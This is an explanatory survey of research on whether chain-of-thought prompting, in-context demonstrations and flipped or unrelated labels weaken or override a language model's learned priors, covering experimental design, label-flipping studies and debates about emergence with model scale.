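# Does chain-of-thought prompting weaken a language model's prior knowledge? The evidence on reasoning prompts, in-context examples and learned priors

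## What a prior is, and how examples and reasoning prompts can act on it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes an answer one token at a time. Its output depends on its weights (the numbers set during training), the prompt (the text a user supplies) and any randomness in sampling. A model's prior is whatever it has learned in training that bears on a question, before the prompt supplies evidence. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is how strongly a person believes something before seeing the data.

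Users often ask a model to reason step by step in writing before it answers. One claim is that this weakens the prior, so that the model relies less on its training and more on the prompt. But "weakens" could mean at least three different things, and each needs a different experiment.

### What pre-training leaves in a model

The longest stage of building a model is usually pre-training, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, also called parameters, to improve its prediction of each next token. A network predicts the word after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" much better if its weights hold the answer, so pre-training stores facts in them even though nobody enters those facts directly. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge, and the model can produce them without any document in the prompt. The usual measure is closed-book question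 answering, in which the model receives a question without supporting text and has to answer from its parameters. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses this test.

Language models learn facts from their training text. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares models pre-trained on ordinary text with models pre-trained on anonymised text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 34.7% of questions correctly after pre-training on ordinary text and 3.9% after pre-training on anonymised text.

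A model can also reach a right answer through skill. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separates facts, which a model has to store one by one, from procedural skills such as reasoning and parsing, which it can compress. The founding year of an obscure museum, for example, can't be derived from anything else. Even if a model can narrow the year to a span of five centuries, about 9 bits of information remain, and Li cites estimates that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Larger models can therefore hold more facts. This complicates comparisons across sizes, because a larger model has more prior knowledge as well as any extra skill at using the prompt. The distinction between facts and skills also limits what reasoning could do for recall. Written steps can work out a sum, but at best they can help a model retrieve the museum's founding year.

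Through the same training, the model learns what words mean. "Positive" often appears near praise and "negative" near complaints, so a model asked to label a film review tends to use those words in their ordinary sense even before it has seen any examples. This part of the prior is called the semantic prior. The prior also includes looser habits, such as assuming a coin is fair when nobody has mentioned a bias.

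### Learning from examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, worked examples in the prompt followed by a new case to complete. They used the term in-context learning for doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with an output. GPT-3's prompts typically had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

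"Learning" may be too strong a word. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises a task it met in training. Later writers call these task learning and task recognition. With ordinary labels both lead to the same answers, and so ordinary accuracy can't separate them. Researchers separate them by tampering with the labels. Unrelated labels replace "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the semantic prior gives no help. Flipped labels exchange the two words systematically, so that the demonstrations contradict the semantic prior. Here is a short flipped prompt, built from film-review snippets in a standard sentiment dataset called SST-2:

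```
Input: a pale imitation
Output: Positive

Input: with purpose and finesse
Output: Negative

Input: trashy time
Output: Positive

Input: charm, cultivation and devotion
Output: Negative

Input: falls flat as a spoof
Output:
```

The semantic prior favours "Negative" for the last line, while the demonstrations favour "Positive". The experimenter flips only the demonstration labels and scores answers against the true labels, so "Negative" counts as correct. Low accuracy therefore means that the model has followed the prompt.

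*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023), the first large study to flip labels, gives the example of a model that scores 80% when the demonstrations carry true labels. If the model follows flipped labels perfectly, its 80 correct answers in every hundred become wrong and its 20 mistakes become correct, so it scores 20%. If it ignores the flip, it stays at 80%. At 50%, which is chance, the model doesn't reliably follow either the demonstrations or its prior, so the demonstrations have neutralised the prior without overriding it. A score must be clearly below 50% to show override, and how far below depends on the size of the test. With 100 test items, the standard error near chance is 5 points, so a score of 45% on one dataset is weak evidence of override.

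A score of 50% also doesn't show whether the model answered at random throughout or kept to its prior on half the items and flipped the rest. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) compares each answer with the true label, the model's own answer without demonstrations, and the label that the demonstrations favour. The second comparison is the useful addition because it shows which answers changed. The paper's headline measure, the "semantic override rate", is less useful. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do that when two labels have been swapped, so the rate is zero whatever the model does.

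Accuracy changes only when a model's answer changes. The margin also measures smaller shifts. It is the log-probability of one answer minus that of its rival, in nats (natural-log units). Suppose "Positive" and "Negative" are the only options. A model that gives "Negative" a probability of 95% has a margin of about 3 nats, and at 73% the margin is about 1 nat. Demonstrations that lower that probability from 95% to 73% remove about two thirds of the margin without changing accuracy.

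### Written reasoning, and the two places a prior can enter

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. In one demonstration, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the question is how many he has now. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11. Theirs first shows that two cans make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The text between question and answer is the rationale, and a model that has seen several rationales will usually write one for the next question. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got models to write rationales without demonstrations by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. Chain-of-thought prompting covers both methods. It is compared with direct answering, in which the model answers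 without writing out any reasoning first.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, who come closest in print to the claim that reasoning prompts weaken a prior, write the process as

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

where X is the set of demonstrations, q the question, r the rationale and a the answer. The bar means "given". In words: the probability that a model writes a particular rationale and then a particular answer equals the probability of the rationale, given the demonstrations and the question, times the probability of the answer, given all of that and the rationale too. This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for any model that writes r before a, and by itself it proves nothing about priors.

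The prior is part of P itself, in the weights that compute both factors, so the formula has no separate symbol for it. It can therefore affect either the rationale or the answer. Given the flipped prompt above, a model may write that the reviewer sounds disappointed and that the sentiment is therefore negative, which settles the label before the answer begins. Or a model may write that bad reviews are labeled "Positive" in these examples and still output "Negative".

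Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of a model's rationales mention the flip. The model follows the flip 90% of the time after those rationales and 10% of the time after the others, so its overall probability of following the flip is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If 60% of rationales mention the flip, the probability rises to 0.58. If the share stays at 30% but the answers always agree with the rationales, the probability falls to 0.30. So if the prior has already shaped the reasoning, tying answers more closely to that reasoning can strengthen the prior's influence. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a change came from the rationales or from how closely the answers follow them.

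Experimenters can study the factors separately. Kojima and colleagues call the model twice. The first call produces the rationale, and the second feeds it back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The rationale is plain text, so an experimenter could read or edit it between the calls. Wei, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a reasoning prompt merely helps a model to reach knowledge from pre-training. In their control, the model writes the rationale after the answer, so the rationale can't affect the answer.

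Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Users can switch it off in some of these models.

### Three readings of "weakens the prior"

On the recall reading, a model can recall fewer of its stored facts when it reasons. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it can't erase a fact, but it can make the fact harder to retrieve. To test this, the experimenter asks closed-book questions, which come with no supporting document, about facts that can't be derived by reasoning, and runs the same model with and without written reasoning. The run without reasoning is essential because a model that answers wrongly after reasoning may never have stored the fact. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one isn't a valid substitute, because the reasoning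 model's extra training changed its weights and may have changed its stored facts.

One refinement is to sample many answers to each question and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model produces a fact in one try out of twenty, a single attempt will usually miss it, but with 50 independent tries pass@k is about 92%. This separates facts the model lacks from facts it seldom produces. The measure suits open-ended questions, because on a yes-or-no question enough guesses will nearly always include the right answer.

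On the override reading, a model is more likely to follow demonstrations that contradict its prior when it reasons. Testing this takes four conditions, with true and flipped labels each run under direct answering and under reasoning. The true-label runs are needed because reasoning may make the model better at the task. For example, direct answering might score 80% with true labels and 60% with flipped ones, while reasoning scores 90% and 50%. Reversing every answer would lower the direct score from 80% to 20%, so the 20-point drop is a third of the possible 60. With reasoning, the drop is 40 points out of a possible 80, or half. Without the direct-answering runs, we would see only the drop from 90% to 50% and could not tell how much of it the demonstrations would have caused without reasoning.

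An experimenter who induces reasoning through demonstrations has to write rationales for the flipped examples, and those rationales either explain the flip or clash with it. Adding them changes X as well as r in the notation above. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" leaves the demonstrations unchanged, so the comparison is cleaner.

If a prior is a default assumption, weakening it means that the model abandons an assumption that was sound. For example, suppose a puzzle mentions a coin and doesn't say that it is biased. The model answers one half when asked directly, but after a long rationale it gives a different answer because it has concluded that the puzzle contains a hidden trick. Testing for this requires questions on which the default is right and the prompt offers no good reason to drop it. The experiment should measure the share of questions that the model gets right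 directly and wrong after reasoning. The direct answer is both the baseline and the only evidence that the model had the default to begin with. Some answers will change between any two runs, so the experimenter should repeat the direct condition to see how many change by chance. The experiment should also include questions on which the default is wrong, because otherwise a model that has become more open to evidence looks the same as one that has become erratic.

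A prior can weaken in one of these senses without weakening in another, and only some kinds of weakening are faults. A model that follows flipped labels more closely is doing what the prompt shows, but dropping a sound default or becoming unable to produce a fact it holds makes a model worse.

### What counts as direct answering

An experimenter can get direct answers from an ordinary model by asking for only the answer or by giving demonstrations without rationales. This is harder with reasoning models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an open-weight model with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, which keeps an empty thinking block before the answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) gets a similar effect by filling the thinking section with a one-line stock statement that the thinking is finished. The model can still write out a solution before its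 final answer, so this isn't strictly direct answering unless the experimenter also restricts the visible text.

These methods can give different results. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a study of models that handle images and video, compares the official "off" setting with a thinking prompt that contains an empty thought. Neither lets the model write any thinking. For Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, the prompts differ only in a flag or a line about effort, but these models were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate with the empty thought. A five-point difference attributed to reasoning could therefore come from how thinking was turned off.

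Users can't turn off reasoning in several of the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that always allow thinking to run. Researchers can therefore compare more reasoning with less in these models, but not reasoning with none. They also can't read the rationale. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, so nobody outside the companies can measure P(r | X, q).

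The reasoning condition can also fail to produce reasoning. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page, Claude may answer a simple factual question without a thinking block, and recall experiments ask simple factual questions. A study that only turns thinking on may therefore end up comparing direct answers with other direct answers. Researchers can catch this by checking the thinking token count returned with each response.

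## Label-swapping experiments and the effect of model size

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in language models' demonstrations with random ones, and scores barely changed. This suggested that the models hardly used the labels. A year later Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, and some large models followed the flipped labels even though these contradicted the ordinary meaning of the words. The two results mostly don't conflict, because the experiments tested different models with different amounts of evidence in the prompt.

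### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Because they had limited resources, they tested GPT-3 and a 13-billion-parameter open model on only six of the datasets. They compared prompts with no demonstrations, demonstrations with correct labels, and demonstrations with labels picked at random from the available ones. Prompts with demonstrations normally had 16.

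Models usually scored much higher with correctly labeled demonstrations than with none. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even labels that were always wrong did limited damage. With them, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple choice, though its classification score fell by nearly 10 points.

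Features of the demonstrations other than correct labels affected performance. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When they used random English words as labels, models that predicted the label directly from the input lost 5 to 16 points. Models given only inputs or only labels scored about the same as models given no demonstrations.

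They inferred that demonstrations mainly show a model what sort of text to expect, which labels are available and how to lay out an answer, while the link between a good review and the word "positive" comes from pre-training. They concluded that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning is defined strictly as picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They also suggested that in-context learning may not work on a task if the model hasn't already captured that correspondence.

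Experiments with random labels can't show whether a model ignores the labels in its demonstrations. On a two-way task, about half of the random labels are still correct, so the demonstrations don't contradict the model's prior and carry no information about how inputs map to labels. A model that ignores labels will fall back on its prior, but so will a model that uses labels and finds no consistent pattern in them.

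The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, reports an 80-point gap in GPT-J's performance between correct and entirely wrong labels on a hate-speech dataset. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong, but the figure for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The effect tended to be smallest on tasks where the model struggled to beat chance even with correct labels, because wrong labels had little room to lower its accuracy.

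*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* finds that the "channel" scoring method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable, is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input. Half of Min and colleagues' set-ups used the channel method.

### Flipped labels

A fully flipped prompt is a harder test because every demonstration supports the wrong answer. Jerry Wei and colleagues gave such prompts to 18 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code), and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM is PaLM with instruction tuning, or further training on many tasks phrased as instructions.

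The study used seven tasks. Two involved classifying sentiment, in film reviews and in financial news. The other five were detecting hate speech, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, spotting duplicate questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and sorting questions into six types. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per class, so 32 for a two-way task, and each dataset supplied 100 test items. The models gave a label without any reasoning, so the results cover only direct answering.

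For the flipping experiment, the researchers dropped the question-type task, which has six labels, and raised the share of flipped labels in steps from 0 to 100%. Flipping half the labels is equivalent to assigning them at random, as Min and colleagues did.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with true labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. Reversing all its answers would have given it 9.7%, so its score fell by about 84% of the drop a full reversal would have caused. Small models' scores barely changed, and often stayed above 50% even with every label flipped. The GPT-3 models fell to about chance but no lower. In the terms used earlier, flipped demonstrations neutralised the prior in GPT-3 and overrode it in text-davinci-002.

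The larger models followed contrary examples more readily, even though they had presumably learned a stronger association between "positive" and praise, which ought to make their priors harder to shift.

When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, accuracy fell in every model, including the smallest, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The label words for this task may be less closely tied to particular sentences than "positive" is to praise, which would leave a weaker prior to override. The researchers didn't test this, but if it is right, whether a model follows swapped labels depends on its prior for the task as well as on its size.

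The other complication is that davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, scored at chance on duplicate questions and entailment even with true labels, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80%. Flipping the labels can't reverse davinci's answers on tasks it can't do, so those two datasets pull its average towards 50% regardless of its results on the other four. Some of its apparent failure to override its prior is therefore failure at the tasks themselves.

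### Unrelated labels

To follow flipped labels, a model has to learn a mapping from the examples and override its prior. With unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar", it only has to learn the mapping. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the ordinary labels with unrelated ones, small models lost much more accuracy than large models.

The size at which models could learn a mapping from the prompt varied by task, and smaller models could learn the easier ones. With eight demonstrations per class, PaLM was near chance on entailment at 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. On hate speech, PaLM improved between 8 billion and 62 billion. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both tasks, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80%. On film reviews, financial news, subjective sentences and question types, even small models beat chance.

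Comparing the two kinds of label gives a fairly direct measure of the semantic prior. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, matched the demonstrated mapping 74 percentage points more often with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels. The task, the number of examples and the complexity of the mapping were the same, so the difference comes from what the label words already meant to the model. The gap was smaller in the smallest models, which often couldn't learn the mapping with either kind of label, and in the largest, which could learn it with both.

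Unrelated labels still don't remove the whole prior. In a control experiment, the researchers also replaced words in the inputs with other words, using the same substitutions throughout each prompt. When they replaced every word, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B fell to chance on almost every dataset. So with unrelated labels alone, the models still relied on knowing what the reviews meant. A model could therefore recognise from its training that the examples are sorted by sentiment, and learn from the prompt only that "foo" stands for negative reviews.

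### How later training changes the balance

PaLM and Flan-PaLM allow a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's models because Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. When every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's stayed at or above chance at every size. By this measure, instruction tuning made the prior harder to override.

Instruction tuning didn't make the models worse at using demonstrations in general. With unrelated labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, most clearly at the smallest size, where it gained 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. There were exceptions, such as a 23-point loss on subjective sentences at 8 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the use of examples and the use of priors, especially the latter. This is plausible because the answers in the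 training data are ordinary words with their ordinary meanings, so a model gets practice at reading demonstrations but never sees a case where "positive" means bad.

The evidence that instruction tuning protects a prior comes from one pair of model families, so the conclusion may not extend beyond PaLM. OpenAI had also fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, but its accuracy fell well below chance when the labels were flipped. The researchers didn't compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether the two shared the same base models.

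Training on arbitrary labels might fix the problem if ordinary labels in the training data cause it. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts built from 22 datasets. They removed the instructions from each prompt and replaced its labels with symbols from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and words. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per class. Because the symbols changed from prompt to prompt, the model could find the right answer only by working out the mapping from these demonstrations. The training took at most a few thousand steps and included no flipped labels.

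They then tested the models on eleven other datasets, with four demonstrations per class. The first two result columns below show average accuracy before and after symbol tuning, for prompts without instructions. Random guessing would average 42.4%. The last column covers only the tasks with two labels.

| Flan-PaLM size | Ordinary labels | Unrelated labels | Gain in following flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
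| 8 billion | 61.6% → 54.3% | 44.2% → 52.8% | 26.5 points |
| 62 billion | 70.0% → 70.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 33.7 points |
| 540 billion | 77.4% → 78.8% | 58.1% → 63.6% | 34.0 points |

Wei, Hou and colleagues flipped the labels of the test items as well as the demonstrations, so a high score means that the model followed the flip. The gains in the last column are large, but Flan-PaLM started far below chance, and symbol tuning raised it only to roughly chance on average. The models clearly followed flipped labels on only some datasets, again including subjective sentences. In most cases, then, symbol tuning neutralised the prior without overriding it.

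Symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM on this test, which implies that PaLM averaged no better than about chance, although it had gone well past chance in the earlier study. The discrepancy could be due to the different datasets or to each prompt having 4 demonstrations per class instead of 16. Either way, the claim that PaLM can override its prior is true only with some qualification about the prompt.

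The 8-billion-parameter model became more flexible but lost 7.3 points of accuracy on ordinary labels, while the larger models had no such loss. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge. The small model's loss is the closest any result here comes to literally weakening a prior, and it came from changing the weights, which a prompt can't do. A short round of training also moved the smallest model's flipping score by 26.5 points with no change in size, so size can't be the only factor in whether a model follows contrary labels.

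### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, put random and unrelated labels into one experiment to measure task recognition and task learning separately. They define task recognition by what the answer depends on. In the notation used earlier for demonstrations X, question q and answer a, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

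P(a | X, q) = P(a | inputs in X, labels in X, q)

In recognition, the model's answer depends on which inputs and labels appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. Random labels change only the pairing, so Pan and colleagues measure recognition by accuracy with random labels. To measure learning, they replace the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and use a template that doesn't mention the task. They reassign the symbols for every prompt, because pre-training gives even "0" some association with "negative". A third condition uses correct ordinary labels.

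They ran this on 16 classification datasets with 14 models from the GPT-3 family and Meta's OPT and LLaMA families. The models had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and the prompts held 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. For OPT and LLaMA, they sampled up to 1,350 test items per dataset, compared with 100 in the flipping study. They sampled only 150 for GPT-3 because of the cost.

Recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With random labels and only eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5. Learning depended more on size. Small models did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, and extra demonstrations hardly helped them. Large models improved steadily with more demonstrations, and at 32 the largest scored well above their random-label results. OPT-66B and davinci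 needed only 16 demonstrations with abstract labels to match their scores with correct ordinary labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but didn't reach its ordinary-label score. All the curves were flatter on entailment than on sentiment.

Model size explains most of the apparent conflict. Min and colleagues worked mainly with models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and 16 demonstrations. Models in that range rely almost entirely on recognizing a task they already know, so scrambling the labels reduces accuracy only slightly. As models grow, accuracy rises with correct labels but stays flat with random ones, so the small gap that Min and colleagues found becomes a large one. In the flipping study, the models that override their priors are the largest ones, which can learn a new mapping well enough for it to compete with the prior. Min and colleagues were right about the models they tested, but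 their suggestion that models can't learn a new correspondence from a prompt was too general.

Accuracy with random labels measures recognition alone only if the model learns nothing from the pairings. A large model that does learn from them will also learn from the wrong ones, which should lower its score. Recognition could therefore improve with model size while accuracy stays flat, because wrong labels do more damage to larger models.

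The studies also disagree about davinci. Pan and colleagues found that it performed as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones, while Jerry Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks unrelated labels hurt its performance more than that of any smaller GPT-3 model. The studies used different datasets, templates and symbols. Davinci also scored at chance with ordinary labels on some tasks, and a low score is easier to match with other labels. Neither result is a good basis for a claim about what a model with 175 billion parameters can do.

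Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed the same two abilities through pre-training. They tested copies of each model saved at different points in training, and counted the abilities as competing whenever one score rose and the other fell by more than a point. This happened often, in some models more than half the time, but it is weaker evidence of competition than it seems, because two scores that drift independently also move in opposite directions about half the time. The effect of size is more informative. In the Pythia models, which have the same training set-up at every size from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the average loss in one ability for a given gain in the other fell sharply as size increased, except at 1 billion.

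### Does the ability to override a prior emerge with scale?

Jerry Wei and colleagues reported that their large models flipped and their small ones didn't, and they called overriding a prior an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Calling the ability emergent therefore adds the claims that scale caused the change and that the change was abrupt.

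The small number of tasks is a bigger concern than sampling error. One of the six datasets behaved differently from the rest at every size, and another choice of six might have given a noticeably different average. Near chance, an average over six datasets of 100 items each has a standard error of only about 2 points, so scores of 22.5% and 31% are much too far below 50% to be explained by which items were sampled.

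The evidence on size is much weaker. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed that the models got bigger in the order of their names. The GPT-3 sizes are also estimates, which the research group EleutherAI made by running OpenAI's models on standard benchmarks and comparing the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, for example, davinci scored 74.8% and the published 175-billion-parameter model scored 76.2%. EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad.

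If the estimate is right, davinci is one of the largest models in the study, and its failure to override its prior counts against the claim that large models do so. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed all the GPT-3 models as "small" because they behaved like small models. This is close to circular, because if a large model counts as small whenever it fails to override its prior, no result could contradict the claim.

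Size was also not the only difference between davinci and the models that did flip. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002, a code-writing model that was the base of its GPT-3.5 series. Davinci and text-davinci-002 therefore differ in base model, fine-tuning and possibly size, and any of these could explain their different results.

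The PaLM models provide the best evidence for an effect of scale, since all three sizes have the same training data and procedure. Accuracy fell more in the larger PaLM models when the labels were flipped, though Jerry Wei and colleagues describe this trend as weaker than in InstructGPT. Three sizes are also very few for judging whether a change is gradual or abrupt.

Another of their experiments suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. They gave models lists of numbers sorted into two classes by a hidden linear rule, a task with almost no semantic prior. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. In PaLM, size made little difference, and the 540-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. They concluded that something other than size must explain the difference between the Codex models, but they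 didn't know what.

The choice of measure can also make a gradual change look sudden. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that many sudden jumps come from scoring models on accuracy, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The same could happen with flipped labels. In an invented example, a model's prior favours "Negative" for a bad review by a margin of 3 nats, and flipped demonstrations push the other way by 1 nat in a small model, 2.5 in a medium one and 4 in a large one. The remaining margins are 2, 0.5 and −1, so the probability of "Negative" goes from 88% to 62% to 27%. The influence of the demonstrations grows by the same amount each time, but the answer changes only in the large model. If most test items behave like this one, accuracy on the original labels stays flat and then collapses.

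Other researchers don't accept that metrics explain everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth measures are wrong for multiple choice, because a model can give the correct option more probability without getting better at telling it from the incorrect ones. The same researchers found that performance on certain tasks stays at chance until a model's pre-training loss (its average error in predicting text) drops below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they still saw this threshold with continuous measures. Two models of the same size can have different losses, so a threshold in loss doesn't necessarily correspond to a particular model size.

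For flipped labels, the margin would be a fair test because it compares the two options directly, which avoids the objection to the other smooth measures. Jerry Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy instead, and their results are compatible with either a real threshold or steady growth that appears in accuracy only in larger models.

Chance in training may also explain some of the jump on entailment between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, can show either a smooth trend or a sudden jump with size, even on continuous measures. The experiments used small-scale tasks such as multiple-choice questions and grammar, so the finding may not carry over to a model like PaLM-540B, and nobody trains a model that large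 many times to check. With only one model at each size, we can't tell how much of the jump another training run would reproduce.

The safest reading is that some of the most capable models of 2022 and 2023 could override a semantic prior with about 32 contrary examples, but most weaker ones couldn't. Later work qualifies this. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters benefited from flipped demonstrations on some tasks when the test labels were also flipped, though this is easier than overriding a prior. Krishna Kumar tested an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model whose accuracy on sentiment fell to about chance with eight flipped examples.

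## Longer prompts and smaller models: how far examples can push a prior

A model that still follows its prior after 32 flipped demonstrations may be unable to override it, or may need more demonstrations. Jerry Wei and colleagues varied the model but not the number of demonstrations in their flipping experiment, so either explanation is possible. Later researchers also varied the number of demonstrations, and most used open models, whose probabilities anyone can inspect.

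### A learning curve from a single prompt

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested ten open models with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks. They got a whole learning curve, with results at every prompt length, from each pass through a full prompt. This works because a model reading a prompt predicts every token, including the demonstrations' labels, from the tokens before it. Its prediction for the 20th label is therefore the answer it would give after 19 demonstrations.

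They recorded accuracy, the log-probability of the right label, and the entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, entropy is 0.69 nats when the model gives each 50%, 0.20 when it gives one 95%, and zero when it gives one 100%. Like the margin, entropy can change while the answer stays the same.

Kossen and colleagues compared the models with an idealised learner, which uses the labels it sees, eventually learns whatever rule they follow, and counts every example equally. They tested three null hypotheses: that a model's predictions don't depend on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, that demonstrations can overcome the preferences a model had before it saw any, and that a model treats all the information in a prompt equally. They rejected all three, concluding that models do learn from labels, but that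 demonstrations don't fully overcome their earlier preferences and that models give some information in the prompt more weight than the rest.

Random labels provide the first evidence against the first hypothesis. Min and colleagues had found that random labels caused an average loss of about 2 points with 16 demonstrations. With as many demonstrations as would fit, LLaMa-2-70B lost 35 points on film reviews and 24 to 30 points on four other tasks. Accuracy also understates the effect. Randomising a fifth of the film-review labels lowered the log-probability of the right answer, but accuracy stayed roughly level until more than half were random.

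Models might have seen all of these tasks in training, so Kossen and colleagues built one that no model could have seen. They took the last 151 messages that two of them had sent each other on Slack, removed links, meeting notes and similar content, and asked models to say who wrote each of the remaining 109. A model can't know in advance how these two people write, even if it may know what authorship identification is. Every model except Falcon-7B-Instruct beat chance, and larger models did better. This is good evidence of task learning in models as small as 7 billion parameters, though it comes from one pair of people. Nobody else can check the result, because the researchers have kept the messages private so that future models can't train on them.

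The same task also serves as a control. Its labels were the two first names, and swapping them made almost no difference to the accuracy of the LLaMa-2 models. So when flipped labels are harder to learn, the cause is the model's prior about which label goes with which input, rather than the flipping itself.

### Flipped labels and the plateau

To test the second hypothesis, Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key, so a high score means the model followed the prompt. In tasks with three or four labels, no label has a single opposite, so they shifted every label by one: world news became "sports", sports became "business", and so on.

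The table shows how many points of accuracy the LLaMa-2 models lost when the labels were flipped, with as many demonstrations as would fit. Standard errors are between 1 and 7 points. The last column shows how much flipping the labels raised the largest model's entropy, in nats.

| Task (demonstrations) | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion | Extra entropy, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (140) | 34 | 14 | 2 | 0.17 |
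| Subjective sentences (79) | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Financial news (73) | 15 | 12 | 13 | 0.40 |
| Hate speech (76) | 26 | 18 | 0 | 0.26 |
| News topics (45) | 47 | 37 | 51 | 1.00 |

On film reviews, subjective sentences and hate speech, LLaMa-2-70B was about as accurate with flipped labels as with ordinary ones, which means it overrode its prior. Falcon-7B-Instruct's accuracy on film reviews fell by 63 points when the labels were flipped, to at most 37%, so it was still answering mostly from its prior after 67 demonstrations.

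Even where LLaMa-2-70B got the flipped answers right, it was less confident in them than it had been in the original labels. Kossen and colleagues found such a gap for nearly every model on tasks it could do at all, and the curves had flattened by the time the prompt was full. They concluded that what a model learns about labels in pre-training has an effect that demonstrations can't remove. They say this contradicts Jerry Wei and colleagues, who reported that large models can override their priors. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Jerry Wei and colleagues counted answers rather than measuring confidence, and by that count LLaMa-2-70B did override its prior on three of these tasks.

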